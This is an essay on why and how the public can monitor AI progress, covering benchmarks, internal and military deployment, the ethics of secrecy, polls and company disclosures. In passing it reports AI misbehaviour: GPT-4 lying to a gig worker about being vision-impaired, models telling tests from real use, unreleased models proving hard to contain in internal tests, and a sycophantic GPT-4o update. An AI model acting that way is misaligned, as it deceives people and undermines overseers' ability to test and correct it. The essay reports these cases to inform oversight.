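# Public monitoring of AI progress: why it matters and how citizens can stay informed about military and commercial advances

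## What public monitoring of AI means, and what the public can see

Public monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means continually collecting and publishing facts about what AI can do, who uses it and how, in a form citizens can use. Companies do some of this when they publish test results for a new model. Researchers, government institutes, auditors and reporters do much of the rest. A few organisations exist largely for this purpose, such as METR, a research group that tests advanced models and describes its mission as informing the public about their capabilities and risks. Most people know AI from chatbots, games and generated pictures, which are a poor sample because the strongest commercial models are in use inside the companies that developed them and armed forces keep most of their AI secret.

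Whittlestone and Clark (2021) presented an early version of the idea, intended for governments, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted states to track AI much as they track inflation or the traffic on major roads. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly so that changes show up. Public monitoring also requires publishing the results in a form that a person without technical staff can follow. A company's confidential report to a regulator may be very good monitoring, but citizens learn nothing from it.

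### Regulation, oversight and evaluation

Public monitoring of AI relies on what others disclose, leak or leave open to measurement. The people who do it can't make rules, as regulators can, or force anyone to answer, as oversight bodies can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses examples of regulation, including California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. In oversight, a legislative committee can subpoena documents, and a court can order a company to hand them over.

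That is a weakness, but rules and subpoenas also depend on somebody knowing what to ask about. A committee is unlikely to demand test results for a model it doesn't know exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines four regulatory frameworks and lists among their gaps that regulators cannot independently determine which AI systems a company runs internally or how those systems operate.

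Monitoring is harder to separate from evaluation. An evaluation tests one or more systems at one moment. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its system. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark classify both as periodic audits and call for a continuous stream of such results. Monitoring therefore consists largely of evaluations, but it also needs someone with the money and access to keep running them.

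### Ability, use and pace

Public monitoring of AI means following what AI can do, where people use it, and how fast it improves. These are worth tracking separately because each can change without the others.

The usual way to measure AI ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, consists of software-engineering problems, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, found that as of February 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. It also found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in an image. Unlike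 with a person, an AI system's success at a hard task is not fair evidence that it can do an easier one, so a single score for "how good AI is" leaves out much of the variation between tasks.

Monitoring AI use means tracking who has a system and what they let it do. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below a tenth. But a mediocre model that helps to decide welfare claims or choose military targets may matter more to a citizen than a brilliant one that writes poems, and the public can't tell from benchmark scores which kind a government has bought.

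Judging the pace of progress requires at least two comparable measurements. A year before the half-hour figure, agents could reliably finish only coding tasks that took a programmer under ten minutes. Comparing two rates can be more useful than knowing either alone. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a government that discovers AI for attacking computer systems is developing much faster than AI for defending them, and acts to correct the balance. Pace also determines how soon published facts go out of date.

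A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so membership changes as new models appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. Its definition also includes specialised models and the agents and robots that run on frontier models. Someone who measures only the models on sale may therefore be measuring models that are no longer at the frontier.

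### Public showcases

How much outsiders can measure depends mostly on where a system is used. They can see the most in demonstrations that companies stage for an audience, less in released products, even less in models that companies use only internally, and the least in classified military systems.

Three game matches shaped the public's picture of AI more than any technical paper did. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer from IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ over six games. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul.

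Each audience saw a machine win but had little way to tell what else it could do. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips and could only play chess. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody could test it further. Watson received its clues as text and had a very fast buzzer. Its win was weak evidence about how it would perform in medicine, where IBM took the brand next. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved a Watson project after spending about $62 million on it. AlphaGo's five games were too few to expose the weaknesses that programs of its kind can have. In 2023, an amateur used a tactic that researchers had found by computer search and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that works on similar principles.

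The matches were also useful evidence of progress. The rules were fixed and public, the opponents' strength was on record, and anyone can still replay the moves. Few of the test scores that companies now publish are as easy to check. The matches also reached people who make decisions. Within days of the Seoul match, the South Korean government announced about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI over five years. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories the country's "Sputnik moment". It is hard to say how much of this the matches caused and how much they only sped up. But a showcase can evidently convince people who would never have opened a journal of something true and important, that these methods now work. Showcases are limited as evidence because the company picks the task and the day, and usually doesn't disclose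 the attempts that went badly.

### Released products

Outsiders can test a product such as a chatbot on tasks they choose. Anyone with an account can ask it questions, and independent testers can run their own benchmarks and publish the scores. The developer usually releases a system card with the model, a document that describes its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Most people who follow AI closely rely mainly on these cards and the outside scores.

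Customers can see a product's answers, but they still have to take the developer's word for how it was trained and for most of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they share about those safeguards. The same review reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than it used to be.

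In a footnote to their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would analyse only commercially available AI and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets. (Clark was then at Anthropic, which develops frontier models.) This was a modest request that companies had little reason to resent at the time, but it now leaves out the models that matter most.

### Models used only inside companies

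Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems available exclusively to the organization that developed them. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company but are also sold outside it. They look instead at the work a model does: writing research code, generating training data, and running safety tests. Their definition seems better, because a model's work inside the company need not change when the model is released. They cite Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used widely in-house during the later stages of its development. Anthropic estimated that a preview version gave its staff an average fourfold productivity gain.

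A model used only inside the company that built it is harder for the public to monitor, since there is no product to test and no release to prompt a system card. It may also be able to do more than publicly released models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an external chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, whereas an internal research system might be able to do both. Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies, and that some might never be released.

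On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would permanently prevent the public from seeing the most advanced models.

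OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed the gap.

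The story has many sources for a report of this kind, but they are anonymous, and any who want AI development to slow have some reason to stress how far it has gone. More importantly, "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and the story doesn't compare benchmark scores for an unreleased model and a public one. Readers learn that people who have seen both kinds of model think the gap is large, but can't learn how large it is.

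The evidence is better in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for numbers *s* greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The points where the function equals zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis says that all the zeros, except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

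On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. According to Mills, the model was again an unreleased "research" version. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later Lean users certified it on the Lean community blog, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, on servers at the University of Waterloo, which also finished without errors.

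None of these people needed access to the model. Like the result of a game match, the proof is public and exact, and anyone can inspect it without trusting the company. It is stronger evidence than a match because no one had to build a machine that does only this. But it reveals almost nothing about the model itself, including its cost, its failures and its conduct on other tasks. The model also did not work alone. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge described more than 250,000 pages of material from the collaboration.

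The same report shows that Anthropic controlled the timing of the announcement. Alpöge made the discovery on a Sunday night, then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list on the stock market. The public heard on Friday, the day after the listing. A five-day delay matters little for a theorem, but it might matter for a new ability to break into computer systems, and outsiders would have no way of knowing about the delay. Researchers such as Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose more about internal models.

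### Classified military systems

Public evidence of a hidden commercial model tends to appear eventually, in the form of a proof, a product or an accident. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, and METR has published an investigation of the incident. Military systems produce less evidence that civilians can examine, and secrecy law can make it a crime for insiders to disclose more.

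Project Maven is among the best-known military AI projects, so it is not typical of them. The US Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Its name and purpose are public, as are some of its contractors, partly because Google employees protested in 2018 against their company's involvement. The department publishes no running record of how often the software misidentifies objects in the field, and the scattered figures that have appeared came largely through reporters. Members of the public also cannot get access to the software to test it themselves.

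Even broad surveys of AI risk tend to leave out military applications. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* calls them an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them because of its research focus.

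## Why citizens should be informed about AI advances

Secrecy about AI advances is a public problem only if citizens need to know about them, since few people feel wronged when companies keep paint formulas or engine designs secret. There are four main reasons to think citizens do need to know. First, people cannot consent to or correct what they have never heard of. Second, they need time to prepare for new abilities. Third, outsiders find mistakes that developers miss. Fourth, a small group that alone knows what its AI can do gains an advantage over everyone else. These reasons require disclosing different facts at different times, and none requires publishing everything.

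### Consent and accountability

Governments use AI, buy it and decide how far companies may go with it, all in their citizens' name. Citizens therefore have a claim to approve these decisions beforehand, at least in outline, and to vote out the people responsible if the decisions were bad. They can do neither without knowing about the decisions, so they also have a claim to be informed. Citizens don't elect the boards of AI developers, but they do elect the politicians who choose whether to regulate those companies, and they can't judge that choice without some idea of what the companies' models can do.

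Because "accountability" can loosely mean almost any kind of good conduct, Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition narrow enough to check against real institutions. In his account, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a parliament, a court or a single journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because facts can be public without anyone in particular examining them. Bovens therefore treats freedom of information as a prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient for it. For example, readers learn something from a system card that a developer publishes by choice, but the developer picked the contents, doesn't have to answer questions about them and may face no consequences if they reveal poor work.

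In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail, which Kant took as a sign of injustice.

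The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a counterexample to Kant's test. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, yet the raid is not unjust. The general rule that police may keep the dates of raids secret would pass the test, so the result depends on how generally the principle is worded, and Kant never specified the right level. The entry endorses a repair by the legal philosopher David Luban, under which failure counts against a principle only if the resistance that defeats it has some moral justification, which the small states have but the mafia lacks.

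With that repair, the test is useful for AI. Suppose a company's principle is to keep its strongest model for itself and let the public believe that the model on sale is its best. Publishing the principle would defeat it, because it depends on a false belief, and the public would have good reason to object. However, a company could openly announce that it holds back some models until it can secure them. But a principle can pass Kant's test and still be unjust. Kant observed that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, since nobody can stop him. The test is also hypothetical, because a principle passes if it could withstand publicity, whether or not anyone publishes it.

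In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) put the number of new US government secrets at more than three and a half million a year, and noted that until recently even the criteria for classifying documents had been secret. He argued that some policies citizens approve of would fail if carried out openly, so a complete ban on secrecy would deny people things they had voted for. He accepted secrecy where it is necessary, on condition of what he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". He and Amy Gutmann explained that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, gives the example of a government that wants secret prisons. It would need its citizens' approval for having such prisons, but would not have to discuss any particular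 one. By the same rule, an army would have to disclose that it uses AI to propose targets, but could keep the list of targets secret.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) contains a serious objection to all this, that citizens can consent to laws and policies without knowing what they contain. On the usual view, a law binds people because a legitimate authority made it, and they must obey it even if they think it is mistaken. If a law's authority doesn't depend on whether people agree with its content, perhaps it doesn't depend on whether they know its content either. Citizens could then authorise the rules under which officials make policy and leave the policies, including secret ones, to the officials.

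This seems right as far as it goes, but citizens still have to set the limits on what officials may do, and somebody has to be able to check that officials stay within them. The essay also distinguishes shallow secrets, which citizens know exist, from deep secrets, whose existence officials conceal. A ban on looking into something cannot guide people who have never heard of it, so it has no authority over them. The objection also applies only to governments that citizens have authorised. An AI company has no such mandate and must defend its silence on other grounds, such as property.

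Sagar raises the more practical worry that officials themselves decide how much they can safely admit. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. If citizens press for reasons, officials can answer in generalities. For about half a century, he writes, they refused requests for even the most general figures on the US intelligence budget, citing danger to sources and methods. In 2007, the year his article appeared, the government began publishing an annual total, and it still does, so the agencies had probably overstated the danger. The consent argument therefore supports telling citizens which kinds of AI their government uses, for what purpose, under what rules and with what results. It also supports having someone other than the user of the AI decide what counts as a detail.

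### Preparation

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Whether he should act on that prospect depends on facts that people don't learn by using a chatbot, such as how often a person has to take over from the software, how well it drives in snow, and when trucking companies plan to buy it.

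People often adapt more slowly than AI improves. Learning a new trade can take years, while AI agents went from completing ten-minute coding tasks to half-hour ones in about a year. Anyone who waits until a system arrives to start adapting will lose wages or suffer damage that earlier action would have prevented. People can start earlier only if somebody tells them what is coming. In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People don't remember their own expectations very reliably, but the answer suggests many had been planning around outdated assumptions.

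Different groups need to know different things about AI. A school or exam board needs to know which coursework AI can complete before it sets the rules for the coming year. A hospital considering a diagnostic system needs to know the system's error rate on patients like its own. The hospital's computer-security staff need to know what kinds of attack AI can carry out, ideally before criminals have the same tools. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, likewise argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials should hear about it immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in the article, wants companies to tell the public about a new ability soon after they notice it, which may be long before they release the model.

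But warnings can be wrong, and people who act on a wrong one may be worse off than people who heard nothing. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still wanted radiologists five years later, and a country that had followed his advice would have had too few. A truck driver who left a well-paid job ten years too soon would also lose income.

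This is a good objection to publishing forecasts as if they were facts, but a much weaker one to publishing measurements. Hinton's prediction went wrong partly because radiologists do more than read images. A dated record of which scans a system reads well, and which parts of the job it does not do, would have let students draw their own conclusions. Withholding this information would not spare people from guessing, since they have to choose a career either way.

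Attackers may also learn from public warnings about attacks and weapons, so it makes sense to tell those who can repair the weakness first and everyone else later. But this works because the people who must act are few and easy to find. Nobody has a list of all the parents, apprentices and small firms whose plans depend on what AI will do next, so the only way to reach them is to publish.

### Error correction

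On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging poor ideas. Users soon posted examples, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. Transformer points out that OpenAI's own testing missed the fault and suggests that external experts might have spotted it.

According to OpenAI's later account, its automated tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results and released it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Researchers had been writing about sycophancy in language models for several years, so an outsider who saw the list of tests beforehand could well have asked why that one was missing. But nobody outside had the list,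 and the fault was exposed because millions of people could use the product. The episode is strong evidence for letting outsiders try a system and weaker evidence for the value of documents about it.

The general argument is that developers will always miss some faults, and that outsiders will find some of these because they use the system for other things, know other subjects and lose no money if a launch is delayed. If outsiders have enough information to find a fault and can report it to someone able to fix it, the system improves. In an earlier example, IBM corrected its face-analysis software after the Gender Shades tests. Outsiders can also find errors of reasoning. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's evidence on whether its o1-preview model could help with biological weapons. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice tests whether the model met the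 company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Readers could notice this problem only because OpenAI published its evidence as well as its conclusion.

A few experts under a confidentiality agreement can investigate some faults more safely than the public can. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, it is better that ten people see the transcript than ten million. But in the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed something and the company overruled them, while public complaint was harder to overrule. A small team also can't try every use that millions of people will find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that come to light after release, because even perfect safety policies would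 not prevent every one. Such a system needs members of the public to know what a fault looks like and where to report it.

### Power

A company whose AI finds security holes or designs products better than anyone else's has an advantage. The advantage is greater if nobody else knows, because people cannot defend themselves against an ability they do not know about, and legislators will not think to limit it. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call companies' internal and often private AI development a serious threat to society.

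Some evidence comes from older kinds of secrecy. Sagar cites Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who studied fifty years of American opinion polls and concluded that control over information about foreign affairs had let successive governments lead public opinion when one would expect them to follow it. Officials can also defend a decision with evidence that they decline to show. As US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales argued that a secret surveillance programme had been extremely helpful against terrorists, but said he could not publicly give examples. An AI company would be in the same position if it asked for light regulation because of medical advances it expected from an internal model. The company might be right, but nobody else could check.

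However, spreading information does not necessarily spread power. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) argues that disclosure often serves business rivals, journalists seeking a story, and the losers of legislative battles who want another chance to change the result. Unlike most citizens, these people have staff to read documents. The Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* is more hopeful, and suggests that open legislatures may be harder for special interests to capture. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's article about holding algorithms to account, argues that openness achieves little when the people it exposes feel no shame and face no penalty.

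All of this limits what publication can achieve, but secrecy would not keep the facts from well-connected people. Investors and senior officials can often get private briefings that voters cannot. Publication narrows that gap at least a little, particularly if a newspaper or a union has the time to explain the documents. The power argument is still the most speculative of the four, because it depends on how far ahead hidden models are and what that lead is worth, and outsiders have measured neither. Companies could inexpensively publish how their best internal model and their best public model score on the same benchmarks. If the difference were small, much of the worry about hidden models would go away.

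### What people feel and what they know

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly and 27% at about the right pace. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults by internet and telephone between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 63%, from a February survey. But in Pew's survey only 19% thought the pace about right, and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents. Some of those who told AP-NORC the pace was about right may therefore have no opinion, although the surveys were seven months apart and other factors could explain part of the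 difference.

The partisan gap varies more between polls than the headline finding does. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. In a poll that YouGov (2026) conducted with *The Economist* around the end of May, the figures were 71% and 66%. Earlier that month, 71% of all Americans answered "too fast" to a similar YouGov question.

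None of these questions tests what people know about AI. A person can sincerely say that AI is moving too fast without being able to name anything new it can do this year. The answer still matters, since people are entitled to object to the direction of their society without first proving their knowledge. But it does not show whether they have heard about AI in welfare offices or armies, or whether they would feel differently if they had.

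Using AI is also a poor substitute for being informed about it, because users get to know only the AI that is on sale. Use is growing rapidly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never use AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in a survey of 1,090 people that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used chatbots daily, and that more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well.

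Pew did test knowledge in an older survey. In December 2022, it asked about 11,000 US adults to pick out the use of AI in everyday situations, such as an email service that sorts out spam. About three in ten got all six questions right. The survey took place only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and it covered where AI is used but not how capable it is. A survey suited to public monitoring would include questions such as whether an AI agent can finish a half-hour programming task without help, or whether the respondent's own government uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. It would offer "don't know" as an answer and include questions about how the same people feel about AI. Researchers could then see whether better-informed people are calmer, more worried or just more specific in their views.

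### Whether the public can use the facts

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that publishing more information increases trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that deception damages trust but secrecy in itself often doesn't. People trust their doctors and relatives without knowing everything about them. A flood of unsorted information confuses readers, and people who know the public will read their words may write something bland or distort the truth. She observed that trust seemed to have declined during the same years that institutions became more open.

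That last observation is weaker than the rest. In the same lectures, O'Neill argues that polls are bad evidence of mistrust, because people tell pollsters that they distrust the police and then call the police when trouble threatens. She can't rely on the same polls to show that openness has failed. Her proposal is more convincing. She wants institutions to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it, and she wants the rest of us to be able to trace a claim to its source and check it. This is a reason to publish fewer and better facts, and it suggests an answer to the objection that ordinary people cannot use technical ones.

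Ananny and Crawford's title makes a related point, that people can see inside a system without understanding it. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and a citizen who downloaded them all would learn nothing from them. Very few people can test milk for bacteria, but the rest still benefit from the date on the carton. Citizens likewise need results that bear on their own decisions, such as the error rate of the software that handles benefit claims in their city. They also need experts who can examine the methods behind those results and object if the methods are bad. The experts must be able to publish their objections, or the public will have to take the results on trust.

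Companies and armies should inform the public about AI advances even if expert regulators check their work. Regulators can compel answers and see material that would be dangerous to publish, but they make mistakes and may become too friendly with the companies they regulate. If all their evidence and decisions are confidential, nobody can correct them. Sagar raises the same problem about courts and legislatures that oversee state secrets for the public, since they also work out of public view and depend on the executive, which controls the material day to day.

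The public hasn't clearly chosen anyone to oversee AI on its behalf. In a Fox News poll on who should do so, 28% of American voters named the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job with AI. These answers make it hard to argue that citizens have knowingly left oversight entirely to someone else, though they don't show that confidential oversight works badly.

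Some people fear that publicity will cause panic or hype. Hype is the more familiar danger, because a company that announces a frightening ability is also advertising a powerful product. Panic is possible too, and a vivid story about one dangerous test could easily mislead people about ordinary use. But the polls show that most Americans were worried while the strongest systems were still hidden from the public, so secrecy has not kept the public calm. It is unclear whether better information would. The best protection against both dangers is probably to publish figures regularly, include the failures, and use the same tests each time, so that people can compare dramatic claims with past results.

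### Who needs which fact, by when, to do what?

Arguments for "more transparency" are hard to assess because they rarely specify who needs which fact, by when, and to do what. It is more useful to ask these questions about a particular fact, as in the examples below.

| Who | Which fact | By when | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Whether their army uses AI to propose targets, and under what rules | Before an election | Support or oppose the policy |
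| A truck driver | Where driverless trucks operate and how often a person has to take over | Years before they reach that driver's route | Decide whether to retrain |
| An exam board | Which coursework AI can complete | Before it sets next year's rules | Change the assessment |
| A hospital's security staff | Which kinds of attack AI can now carry out | Before attackers can do the same | Protect the weakest systems |
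| Outside researchers | Which tests a developer ran, and the results | Before release, where possible | Point out gaps and errors |
| Legislators | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | While a bill is under debate | Decide which models the law should cover |

A fact about AI helps citizens only if they need it, receive it in time and can act on it. Voters do not need the date of a military operation to judge the policy behind it. Hospital staff need to know that a type of attack has become possible, but they can usually protect themselves without the code that performs it. A true and relevant disclosure can also come too late to be useful, as when an exam board learns in June what AI could already do the previous September. If the people who need a fact have no way to act on it, publishing it will not help until someone gives them one.

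The test is too strict about who needs a fact. Nobody could have named in advance the users who would expose GPT-4o's flattery, or said exactly what they would need to see. Error correction depends on people nobody can identify beforehand, so "anyone who cares to look" must be an acceptable answer, at least where misuse of the fact would do little harm.

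## What AI companies disclose, by choice and by law

Most published facts about commercial AI come from the companies that build it. Companies disclose some information by choice and some because the law requires it, and either kind may go to everyone or only to officials. A transparency law may therefore make nothing public. California requires large developers to report on the risks of their internal models, but the reports go to a state office that must restrict who sees them. Voluntary disclosure can be private too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes agreements under which five companies let a US government centre test their models before release. Citizens learn the results only if the centre or the company publishes them.

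### System cards

The main public document about a new model is its system card. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a short document stating its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards of frontier models are much longer, some over a hundred pages. They usually give benchmark scores, results of tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons, any signs of deception, and the safeguards the company has added.

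Some of what companies disclose reflects badly on them. The system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, described a test in which the model asked a gig worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Few people outside OpenAI would otherwise have known about this. In the technical report on the same model, however, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, citing competition and safety.

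Omissions of this kind are still common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what companies disclose, found that developers usually publish test results but say too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information a high score is hard to interpret, because the model may have done well only by having seen the questions in training.

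The company also decides when to publish a card, unless a law sets the timing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of the index by some of its creators, notes that Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 very late, and that British lawmakers criticized the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Even a card published on time normally appears when a model goes on sale, perhaps after months of work inside the company. Companies can disclose results earlier. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

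### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy, and another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, which governments have bought it and whether the company reports misuse.

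For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven (30%) did, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's website. For six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information, using an AI agent to help find documents.

The average score was about 41 out of 100 (some summaries give 40), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each. The large American developers were in between. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13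 companies published none of the key figures on energy, carbon emissions or water.

The fall from 58 overstates how much more secretive the industry became. The researchers had changed the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and requiring more useful answers on some old ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26 and the other two 14 each. Without these four the mean would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Participation also affects the scores, because a company that writes its own report can include information it had never published.

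Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. A change of indicators can't explain either omission, and IBM and the business software company Writer raised their scores considerably despite the change.

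The index counts how many questions a company answers, which is not quite what a citizen wants to know. Disclosing water use adds as much to the score as naming the outsiders who tested the model before release. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but IBM's models are not among the most capable, so the fullest disclosure covers models that pose less of a problem. The latest edition on the project's website is the 2025 one, published on 9 December 2025.

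### Use and harm after release

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what the public can learn about a model's effects once people are using it. The Partnership, a non-profit whose partners include several large AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents by or about 13 organisations and rated their progress. The leading organisations had made "significant" progress in sharing information about how people use their models, but only "moderate" progress in reporting incidents and violations of their policies. The rest of the field had made "limited" progress in reporting incidents and violations. Their progress in sharing usage information is unclear, because the published summary lists it as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

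According to the Partnership, the public now has more information than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. One explanation is that usage figures, unlike harm figures, also serve as advertising. Companies do report child sexual abuse material, probably because US law requires online services to report it when they find it. The prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

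### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines when published facts change what organisations do. It studies targeted transparency, their term for laws that make organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a stated public purpose. In their account, such a law works when people come across the facts, understand them and make different decisions as a result, and the organisation then notices those decisions and concludes that improving is worthwhile. Even accurate disclosure achieves nothing if people ignore the facts or the organisation can ignore their decisions without harming itself.

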